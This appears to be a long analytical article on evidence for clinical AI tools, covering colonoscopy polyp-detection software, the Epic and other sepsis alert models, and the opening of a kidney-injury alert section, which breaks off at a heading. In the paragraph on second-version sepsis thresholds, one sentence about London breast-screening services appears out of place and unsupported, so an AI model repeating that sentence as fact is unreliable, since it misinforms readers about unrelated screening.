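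Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found an even smaller gain. Among 914 patients, ten German examiners with more than ten years' experience each had a detection rate of 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without it, a difference of 1.6 points (interval −4.5 to 7.7). The earlier trials' average gain of 21% would add 6.9 points to the 32.9% rate. That is within the interval, so this trial doesn't rule it out. Lux and colleagues had planned for a gain of 9 points, and they calculate that confirming a gain of 1.6 points would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

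Skilled endoscopists may gain less from AI partly because the adenoma detection rate counts each patient once, however many adenomas the endoscopist finds. Flagging a second adenoma doesn't raise the rate, so an endoscopist who already finds one in most patients who have any has little room to improve. But the evidence that skill reduces the benefit is mixed. When Shinozaki and colleagues restricted their analysis to trials with only experienced endoscopists, the gains stayed about the same.

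The boxes themselves may also account for only part of the gain, because in nearly all these trials the endoscopists knew whether the software was on. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study by Sinonquel and colleagues in which the endoscopist couldn't see the software's output while a second observer watched it. The boxes added only 1.1 percentage points to the detection rate. But the Korean paper cites a double-blind trial with a sham system that still found a gain. Because the results of these two blinded studies differ, they can't settle how much enthusiasm contributed to the gains in the other trials.

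### Three months at Stanford

The best-known null result comes from Stanford, where Ladabaum and colleagues tested the GI Genius device from February to May 2022 to see what happened with minimal preparation. Endoscopists got the standard training, and the team taped signs to the monitors as a reminder to consider switching the software on. Nobody told the endoscopists what the study was meant to test. They used the device in 97% of eligible colonoscopies, so low use can't explain the result.

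The analysis covered 24 endoscopists and compared 619 screening or follow-up colonoscopies from before the installation with 619 from after it. Each endoscopist contributed the same number to both periods, so staffing changes could not affect the average. Detection was 41.8% before and 40.1% with the software. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.89 to 0.78, which could also be due to chance. The five control units supplied another 538 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 553 from the later one. The difference-in-differences estimate was an odds ratio of 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56).

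The trials' result, a rise from 36.7% to 44.7%, is an odds ratio of about 1.4, which is well inside that interval. By a rough calculation, a study this size would have had about a 60% chance of a significant result if the software had worked as well at Stanford as in the average trial. The chance falls to about one in three if the effect was the smaller one found in trials of GI Genius alone. A null result was therefore quite likely even if the trials were right.

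The Stanford team had expected the software to help the weaker endoscopists most. It did not noticeably help any group, which counts against a ceiling effect as the main explanation. But each third of the endoscopists did only around 200 colonoscopies per period, far too few to detect a moderate gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist (Zhou, 2025), reports that the unit did not keep the software. Dropping it may have been a sensible purchasing decision, but the trial data were much stronger evidence about whether the software can work.

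### Pooling the studies of routine use

Single studies are too small to settle the question, so comparing pooled results is fairer. Eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients gave a risk ratio of 1.11 (0.97 to 1.28). In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024) pooled twelve such studies with 11,660 patients and got 1.13 (1.01 to 1.28). The two estimates are nearly the same, although only the second is statistically significant. The two sets of studies almost certainly overlap, so neither result independently confirms the other.

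For the eight studies, the comparison formula gives a difference of ln(1.21) − ln(1.11) = 0.086. The standard errors are 0.027 for the trials and 0.071 for routine use, which combine to 0.076. The trials' risk ratio is therefore 1.09 times the routine-use ratio, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.26. The table gives the same calculation for Wei's twelve studies and for GI Genius, the only device with enough routine-use studies for a separate analysis.

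| Comparison | Trials | Routine use | Trials ÷ routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices, eight routine-use studies | 1.21 (1.15–1.28) | 1.11 (0.97–1.28) | 1.09 (0.94–1.26) |
| All devices, twelve routine-use studies | 1.21 (1.15–1.28) | 1.13 (1.01–1.28) | 1.07 (0.94–1.22) |
| GI Genius only, four routine-use studies | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) | 0.96 (0.85–1.07) | 1.20 (1.05–1.36) |

For all devices together, the best guess is that the gain in routine use is about half as large as in trials. The data are also compatible with no shortfall, so they do not establish a contradiction.

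Wei and colleagues were more pessimistic and called the improvement "clinically minimal", based on raw totals of 36.3% detection with the software and 35.8% without it. Those totals are misleading because more than a third of the patients came from one Israeli study, in which detection fell from 35.2% to 30.3%. The pooled ratio of 1.13 compares patients within each study first and gives that study less influence. Applied to a starting rate of 36%, it means a gain of nearly 5 percentage points, which is too large to call minimal. But the studies' results differ so much that neither the raw difference nor the pooled ratio is a good prediction for a particular clinic.

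The GI Genius row is the strongest sign of a real conflict, since its last interval excludes 1. But the comparison only just reaches significance with the wider interval for GI Genius in Soleymanjahi's review, and the four studies behind the routine figure are weak. Three, including the Israeli one, used only historical controls (earlier patients at the same place). One of those three took its baseline from the endoscopists' earlier polyp-removal rate, which is a different measure. The fourth study, from Stanford, had an adjusted estimate that favoured the software, but the pooling appears to use its raw fall from 41.8% to 40.1% instead.

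Ten of Wei's twelve studies used only historical controls, so other changes over time could have biased their results in either direction. At Stanford, this bias would have made the software look worse. A Japanese study, the only one in the set to rely on a comparison of patients examined over the same period, found an increase from 19.9% to 26.4%.

Later studies of routine use also found gains, but of very different sizes. In the Korean hospital, a nurse sent patients to whichever endoscopy room was next in the normal workflow, and only two of the four rooms had the software. Detection was 35.9% with it and 26.4% without. However, the endoscopists knew the team was monitoring them, and one author works for the company that makes the system. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 procedures and reports detection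 of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 (1.04 to 1.21).

Britain's COLO-DETECT trial randomised 1,966 patients in routine practice at 12 centres to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius. Shinozaki and colleagues list its detection rates as 57% with the device and 49% without it. The trial used the same device as the Stanford study but had a far better control group, so it is unlikely that GI Genius simply stops working outside research centres.

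### Attention and the bowel wall

Ladabaum and colleagues, at Stanford, suggest several reasons for the shortfall in routine use, if it is real. Endoscopists in trials knew the design and the hypothesis, could see whether the software was on, and knew that their performance could affect the result, so they may have inspected the bowel more carefully. In the Stanford unit, some endoscopists may have dismissed correct prompts or ignored suspicious spots that the software had not boxed.

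The Stanford team worried most that endoscopists had exposed less of the bowel wall without realising it, out of a "false sense of comfort" that the software would catch whatever mattered. Their data can't test this, because nobody measured exposure. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited in several papers, offers some indirect support. Endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

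The software can only detect polyps in the parts of the bowel that the endoscopist exposes. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy* pools four trials of a cuff whose flexible arms flatten the folds of the bowel. Adding the cuff raised detection by 13% (4% to 22%) compared with the software alone. So some polyps remain out of view when endoscopists use AI, but this doesn't show that using AI makes them expose less of the bowel.

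In the pooled trials, endoscopists spent about half a minute longer withdrawing the camera when they had the software. At Stanford and in Lux's German practices they took no longer, and neither study found a clear gain in detection. The extra time doesn't seem to explain most of the extra adenomas found in the trials, because the benefit remained largely the same when Shinozaki and colleagues kept only trials with no significant difference in withdrawal time. Some of the extra time may have been spent dealing with the additional polyps.

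### When the control group changes

All these explanations depend on the trials' control groups being representative of ordinary colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that joined the ACCEPT trial and introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software automatically switched on for some days and off for others, following a random schedule.

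The team compared how endoscopists performed without the software before and after it was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%) in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

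In the same later months, endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) when the software was on. This one figure gives opposite answers depending on what it is compared with:

- A trial compares it with unaided examinations from the same period. The risk ratio is 25.3 / 22.4 = 1.13, an apparent gain.
- A before-after study compares it with unaided examinations from before the software arrived. The risk ratio is 25.3 / 28.4 = 0.89, an apparent loss.

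Neither ratio is statistically significant on its own (the intervals are roughly 0.94 to 1.37 and 0.76 to 1.05), but the mechanism could affect any trial in which endoscopists work both with and without the software. If using the software makes them less attentive when it is off, the trial measures the benefit against a weakened control group. Even with flawless randomisation, it will then overstate what a clinic without AI would gain by buying the software, although it correctly measures the benefit of switching it on for endoscopists who already use it.

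A modest effect of this kind could account for the whole gap between the pooled results. If unaided detection in the trials was about 8% below normal, at 36.7% instead of 40%, correcting for this would lower the risk ratio from 1.21 to 1.11. Detection fell by 21% in the Polish study. If it had fallen that much in every trial's control group, the software's true risk ratio would be about 0.95, a slight harm. Budzyń and colleagues say only that lower detection in the control groups might explain the trials' gains "at least in part".

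### Did the Polish endoscopists lose skill?

The most serious objection is that the two groups of patients may not be comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free slots with people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients in the later unaided group were slightly younger and more often male. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy, so the team could not fully adjust for differences in those reasons.

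A change in patients could explain all three detection rates without any loss of skill. If the people from the waiting list had fewer adenomas, unaided detection would fall to 22.4% and the software would raise it to 25.3%, a gain similar to those found in other studies. A loss of vigilance could explain the rates equally well. Data from similar centres without the software would have helped to separate the two explanations, as the control units did at Stanford, but the Polish study did not include any.

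In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits more likely. Zhou noted that the paper doesn't report withdrawal times or make clear whether later patients were randomly assigned to go without AI. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

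Zhou also found the argument about other trials hard to support without checking whether the control-group endoscopists in each trial had been using AI. In most trials that randomise patients, the same doctors examine both groups, so exposure is probably common. It is less clear whether that exposure affects detection. Hsu and colleagues found no decline in their control group, with detection at 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. This is mildly reassuring, but each half lasted more than a year, so a fall in the first few weeks, like the one suspected in Poland, would have lowered both halves equally.

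In December 2025 the journal published letters about the study. In one, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may redirect their effort when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. An endoscopist who trusts the software's boxes might scan each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the bowel wall. They saw this as harmful only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse, and recommended regular practice with the software off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and asked for trials to test it. They stood by the suggestion that weakened control groups may have exaggerated AI's benefit.

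The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had GI Genius, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The outcome was the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% across the three phases, with an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the last phase against the first. For the seven inexperienced endoscopists, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment only the rise during use was significant.

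This is some evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but the interval is also compatible with a moderate one. The phases also came in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden a decline. The result is less relevant to the trials because the Norwegian team measured unaided performance after the software had been removed, while the Polish endoscopists were switching between days with AI and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is removed. If so, it would still be present in trials, where endoscopists examine control patients without AI while continuing to use it on others. The Polish finding is too vulnerable to confounding to be strong evidence by itself, but nobody has yet ruled out the problem it describes.

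### One set of evidence, three recommendations

Three expert panels issued guidance on the software in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against it in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025). *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), from a panel convened with the medical journal *The BMJ*, made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025).

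The split had little to do with trials versus deployment data. The Hospitalist (2025) reported that the American and BMJ panels worked from a shared evidence review, and the European panel used the BMJ group's results. The BMJ and European panels both relied on the 44 trials and on a simulation of the extra detection's effects over ten years. For every 10,000 people who have a colonoscopy, the simulation predicts 71 bowel cancers with the software and 82 without it, and 13 deaths instead of 15. But 635 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies, about 58 for each cancer prevented.

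The BMJ panel read this as little or no benefit, with burdens likely to affect many patients. The European majority thought most people who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept more follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. Both positions are reasonable, and more precise detection rates would not have settled the disagreement. The American panel considered the evidence on cancer too uncertain to support either position, though AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls adenoma detection "an important surrogate outcome".

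The simulation relies on that surrogate to convert extra detection into prevented cancers, using the association between detection and cancer seen across doctors. It therefore assumes that detecting an adenoma with software prevents as much cancer as detection by a more careful endoscopist. It also uses the detection gain measured in the trials. If the gain in routine use is about half as large, the software would prevent closer to five or six cancers per 10,000 people, with less extra follow-up.

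Only long-term data on cancer can replace these assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to studies such as ACCEPT, which is still under way, to show whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths. At the Polish centres in ACCEPT, doctors examine control patients on days when the software is off and use it on other days. If that arrangement does make doctors less careful, some of their control patients will develop cancers that an endoscopist who had never used AI would have prevented, and these extra cancers will make the software look more beneficial than it is.

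## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals adopted sepsis alerts well before anyone had good evidence about them. The best-known one, the Epic Sepsis Model, was running in hundreds of American hospitals by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan found it much less accurate than its vendor had reported. Whether alerts reduce deaths is also disputed. In studies of routine use, fewer sepsis patients die after a hospital introduces an alert, but there is less randomised evidence, and it is harder to interpret.

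### What the alert does

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 11 million sepsis deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. In the first hours, doctors try to give fluids and broad-spectrum antibiotics, take blood cultures and measure lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. If blood pressure stays low, they add drugs to raise it.

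Prompt treatment of sepsis seems to matter a great deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Patients who are treated late may differ in other ways, so the effect of the delay itself could be smaller. Early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals would like a warning before it becomes obvious.

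An alert built on patient records uses data that staff have already entered, such as pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, drugs and earlier diagnoses. A rule-based alert fires when a few of these values cross fixed limits. A statistical model combines many of them into a risk score, and the hospital chooses the score at which a message appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. The message helps only if someone reads it, examines the patient and starts treatment sooner than they would have without it.

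Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

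### The Michigan study

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that the company had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

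Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (0.62 to 0.64). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

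Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospitalisations, so 1,000 hospitalisations would include 70 with sepsis and 930 without. The model would flag 23 of the 70 and 158 of the 930. The positive predictive value is therefore

(0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) = 0.13

or about one correct alert in eight. Better sensitivity alone would not have solved this, because patients without sepsis are so numerous. If the model had caught every case at the same specificity, only 31% of its alerts would have been right. At its actual sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of 97.5% for half of its alerts to be right.

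Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one in 38 flagged hospitalisations. Those 183 were 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Healthcare IT News, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, wrongly reported the 7% as the share of sepsis patients missed by clinicians that the model identified, which must have been higher.

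### Why the same model can have several AUCs

One of the Michigan researchers acknowledged in the university's announcement that Epic had not miscalculated, but said that it had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called "imprecise". A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay. Michigan's definition drew on clinical criteria, which also give a time of onset, so the team could exclude scores from after sepsis began.

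The model's measured performance also depends on which clinical definition of sepsis is used. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing anyone the scores, and applied three standard definitions to the same patients. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to measure hospital quality, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 patients counted as having sepsis.

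Timing has an even larger effect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version's scores for 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and varied the time after which it stopped counting predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
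| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure is useless as a measure of early warning, because high scores for patients who already had sepsis count as successes. Even the middle row overstates how well the model gives early warning. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, fluids or antibiotics before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' own suspicions.

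The AUC of 0.47 probably understates the model's accuracy a little. Records contain less information early in a stay, and the AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting so early. Patients with sepsis also had only a few hours to reach a high score, while many others had days, which may be why the AUC fell below chance.

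A sepsis model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the analysis counts patients or predictions. A patient-level analysis gives each hospitalisation a single score, usually the highest, whereas a prediction-level analysis checks whether sepsis followed each forecast within a set number of hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both analyses for the second version of the model, using 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, with 6 false alerts for every true one by patient and 24 by prediction.

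Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level figure is inflated. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The team also simulated silencing the alert for eight hours each time it fired, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

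The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In Dutta's data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, which probably lowered its AUC.

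Epic's accuracy claim still failed at Michigan. Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 don't measure exactly the same thing, but the 0.63 is closer to what a hospital needs to know, which is whether the model gives warning before sepsis begins. The first version of the model also did badly in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments there. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes.

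Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In all of these studies, accuracy fell at new sites but did not reverse.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it.

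The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right on average this time, but a hospital could not have used them to tell whether to expect 0.82 or 0.92. The model tended to do better where more of the sepsis began before or soon after the patient arrived. Infections that develop later in a hospital stay are harder to predict.

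Wong and colleagues also ran the old model silently on the same patients. The new model performed better at every site, but the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so much of the apparent improvement since the 2021 study may come from differences in patients and definitions.

False alerts remain the main problem. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alerts or far too few. London breast-screening services found a similar problem with their AI. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The share was highest at Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth, where the model had a better AUC.

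If only sepsis in the 12 hours after an alert counts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Silencing repeated alerts reduces the total but doesn't make the rest more accurate.

Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy. Scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the team left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live, so they could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Some false alarms would then have been counted as correct, though the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. Bias in the other direction is also possible, since early treatment can prevent the sepsis that an alert predicted and make a good model look inaccurate.

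By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. The researchers did not design their study to test whether the model reduces deaths.

### TREWS and the prompt response

The best-known claim that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model whose alerts prompt a doctor or other provider to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. The researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

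Patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours had 18.7% lower in-hospital mortality than the other flagged patients (interval 9.4% to 27.0%), after adjustment for recorded differences. The absolute difference was 3.3 percentage points. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) summarise these results in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones and has no group without the system. Even if quick responses save lives, the study doesn't show how many of these patients would have been treated just as quickly without TREWS.

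The comparison is also confounded, because nobody assigned the quick responses at random. A provider can confirm an alert quickly when the patient has a textbook case of sepsis, or when the ward has enough staff. Both might improve survival by themselves. An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 500 patients have a clear presentation and a 10% risk of death, while another 500 have a confusing one and a 20% risk, and that prompt confirmation has no effect on anyone. If providers promptly confirm 70% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones, then:

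- 550 patients have a prompt confirmation (350 clear, 200 confusing), and 75 of them die, or 13.6%.
- 450 patients do not (150 clear, 300 confusing), and 75 of them die, or 16.7%.

The difference is 3.0 points, or 18%, about the same as in the TREWS study, even though confirming the alert had no effect. The researchers adjusted for such differences where the records captured them, but records rarely show how confusing a case looked at the bedside. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if providers respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias from confounding, which seems fair.

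The evaluation of COMPOSER, a deep-learning alert for nurses in two emergency departments, has a somewhat better design. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared deaths among 6,217 sepsis patients with those a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. Taj and colleagues report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted (0.3 to 3.5), or 17% in relative terms. The study compares care with and without the alert, but it has no control hospital, so it still has the main weakness of a before-after study.

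### Six trials and thirty other studies

*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 36 studies of sepsis alerts. The risk ratio for death was 0.69 (0.59 to 0.80) in the 30 non-randomised studies and 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17) in the six randomised trials. The trials' risk ratio was therefore 1.23 times that of the non-randomised studies (0.86 to 1.76). The estimated reduction in risk was about half as large in the trials, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

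Zhang and colleagues also combined the two sets in a Bayesian analysis. They took a prior estimate from the non-randomised studies and updated it with the randomised ones, which gave a risk ratio of 0.71 (0.62 to 0.81). This figure shouldn't reassure anyone who distrusts the non-randomised studies, because they contribute more than four-fifths of it when each set is weighted by its precision, and any bias in them affects the result.

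Most of the non-randomised studies compare sepsis patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, but the alert can change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, 18 of whom die. An alert then leads doctors to test more people and find 20 more patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 18% to 15.8%, even though the alert has saved nobody.

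Kim and colleagues found a risk ratio for death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) for alerts in emergency departments, but only one of their 22 studies was randomised. They judged 16 of the 22 to be at low risk of bias, which on their scale means comparable to a good randomised trial. That rating is too generous for simple before-after comparisons.

The six trials in Zhang's review had a different weakness in that they were small, with 2,938 patients in total. If 14% of sepsis patients die, as in Kim's review, a trial would need about 8,000 sepsis patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in deaths. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence against a benefit.

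Trials give clearer results on speed. One of the six, covered in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, tested Epic's own model in 598 randomised emergency patients and also sent the alert to a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and that patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. So a model with a poor record on accuracy still appears to have helped patients in one emergency department, perhaps because the pharmacist could act on the alert immediately.

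In a Thai trial of 574 patients, a machine-learning alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The control group had an older, rule-based alert, so the trial doesn't show how much the new alert improves on having none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that machine-learning alerts also prevent more deaths than rule-based ones, with risk ratios of 0.56 and 0.73 respectively. That difference could easily be due to chance, and they classed Epic's statistical model as a rule-based alert.

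### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, is far larger than all the earlier trials combined. It was a stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals, where 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert in random order between 2019 and 2021. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. Before each ward switched it on, the same alert ran in the background, unseen by staff, according to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days among all ward patients, so a change in who counted as having sepsis could not affect it.

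Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died on wards with visible alerts, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment for time period and the clustering of patients by ward, the risk ratio was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment.

Adjustment was necessary because patients with visible alerts entered the trial later on average, as always happens in this design, and therefore further into the Covid-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of them had Covid-19, against 5.2% of the control patients, and more had weakened immune systems. We would expect more of them to die, so equal crude death rates could well hide a benefit. But the adjusted estimate depends on how well the statistical model captured the course of the pandemic, and wards that became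 intensive care units had to drop out of the analysis for a time.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Only about 15% of patients on the wards with visible alerts triggered one. If half of all deaths were among those patients, deaths among them would have to fall by 30% for total deaths to fall by 15%. Their care changed, but not dramatically. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alert was hidden, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%.

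The adjusted results also include possible harms. With visible alerts, the odds of an emergency call for a patient in sudden collapse were 24% higher (2% to 50%), and the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney support were 20% higher (11% to 31%). Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotic treatment, also increased. More aggressive treatment could have caused some of these increases, but so could the pandemic. If the harms are doubtful because the adjustment may have failed, the lives saved are equally doubtful.

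The trials show that sepsis alerts can speed up antibiotics. They also suggest that alerts reduce deaths, but don't establish it. The pooled non-randomised studies found a reduction in deaths of nearly a third, which is probably too optimistic. SCREEN is the strongest evidence that alerts save lives, but it tested a rule based on three bedside signs, so it provides little evidence about the Epic model. Wong and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to study how the second version affects deaths.

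## Kidney-injury alerts in hospitals

Many hospitals also have alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. In the best-known study of routine use, fewer patients with the condition died after a hospital group introduced the alerts. Randomised trials before and after that study have found no effect on deaths. Several of these trials were large, unlike most trials of sepsis alerts, and their results are probably correct.

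### What sets off the alert

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, so a rising level in the blood means the kidneys are working less well. By the standard definition, a patient has acute kidney injury when creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its lowest level of the past seven days. Larger rises count as stage 2 or 3. A computer can apply this rule to every blood test without a risk model and alert whoever next opens the patient's record.

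About 15% of hospital patients have acute kidney injury, according to *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. After an alert, a doctor should look for the cause, repeat the blood test, check whether the patient has too little fluid or too much, and reconsider drugs that can damage the kidneys, such as ibuprofen and similar painkillers. But the injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it sooner may have little to offer.

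### Half a million patients in Pittsburgh

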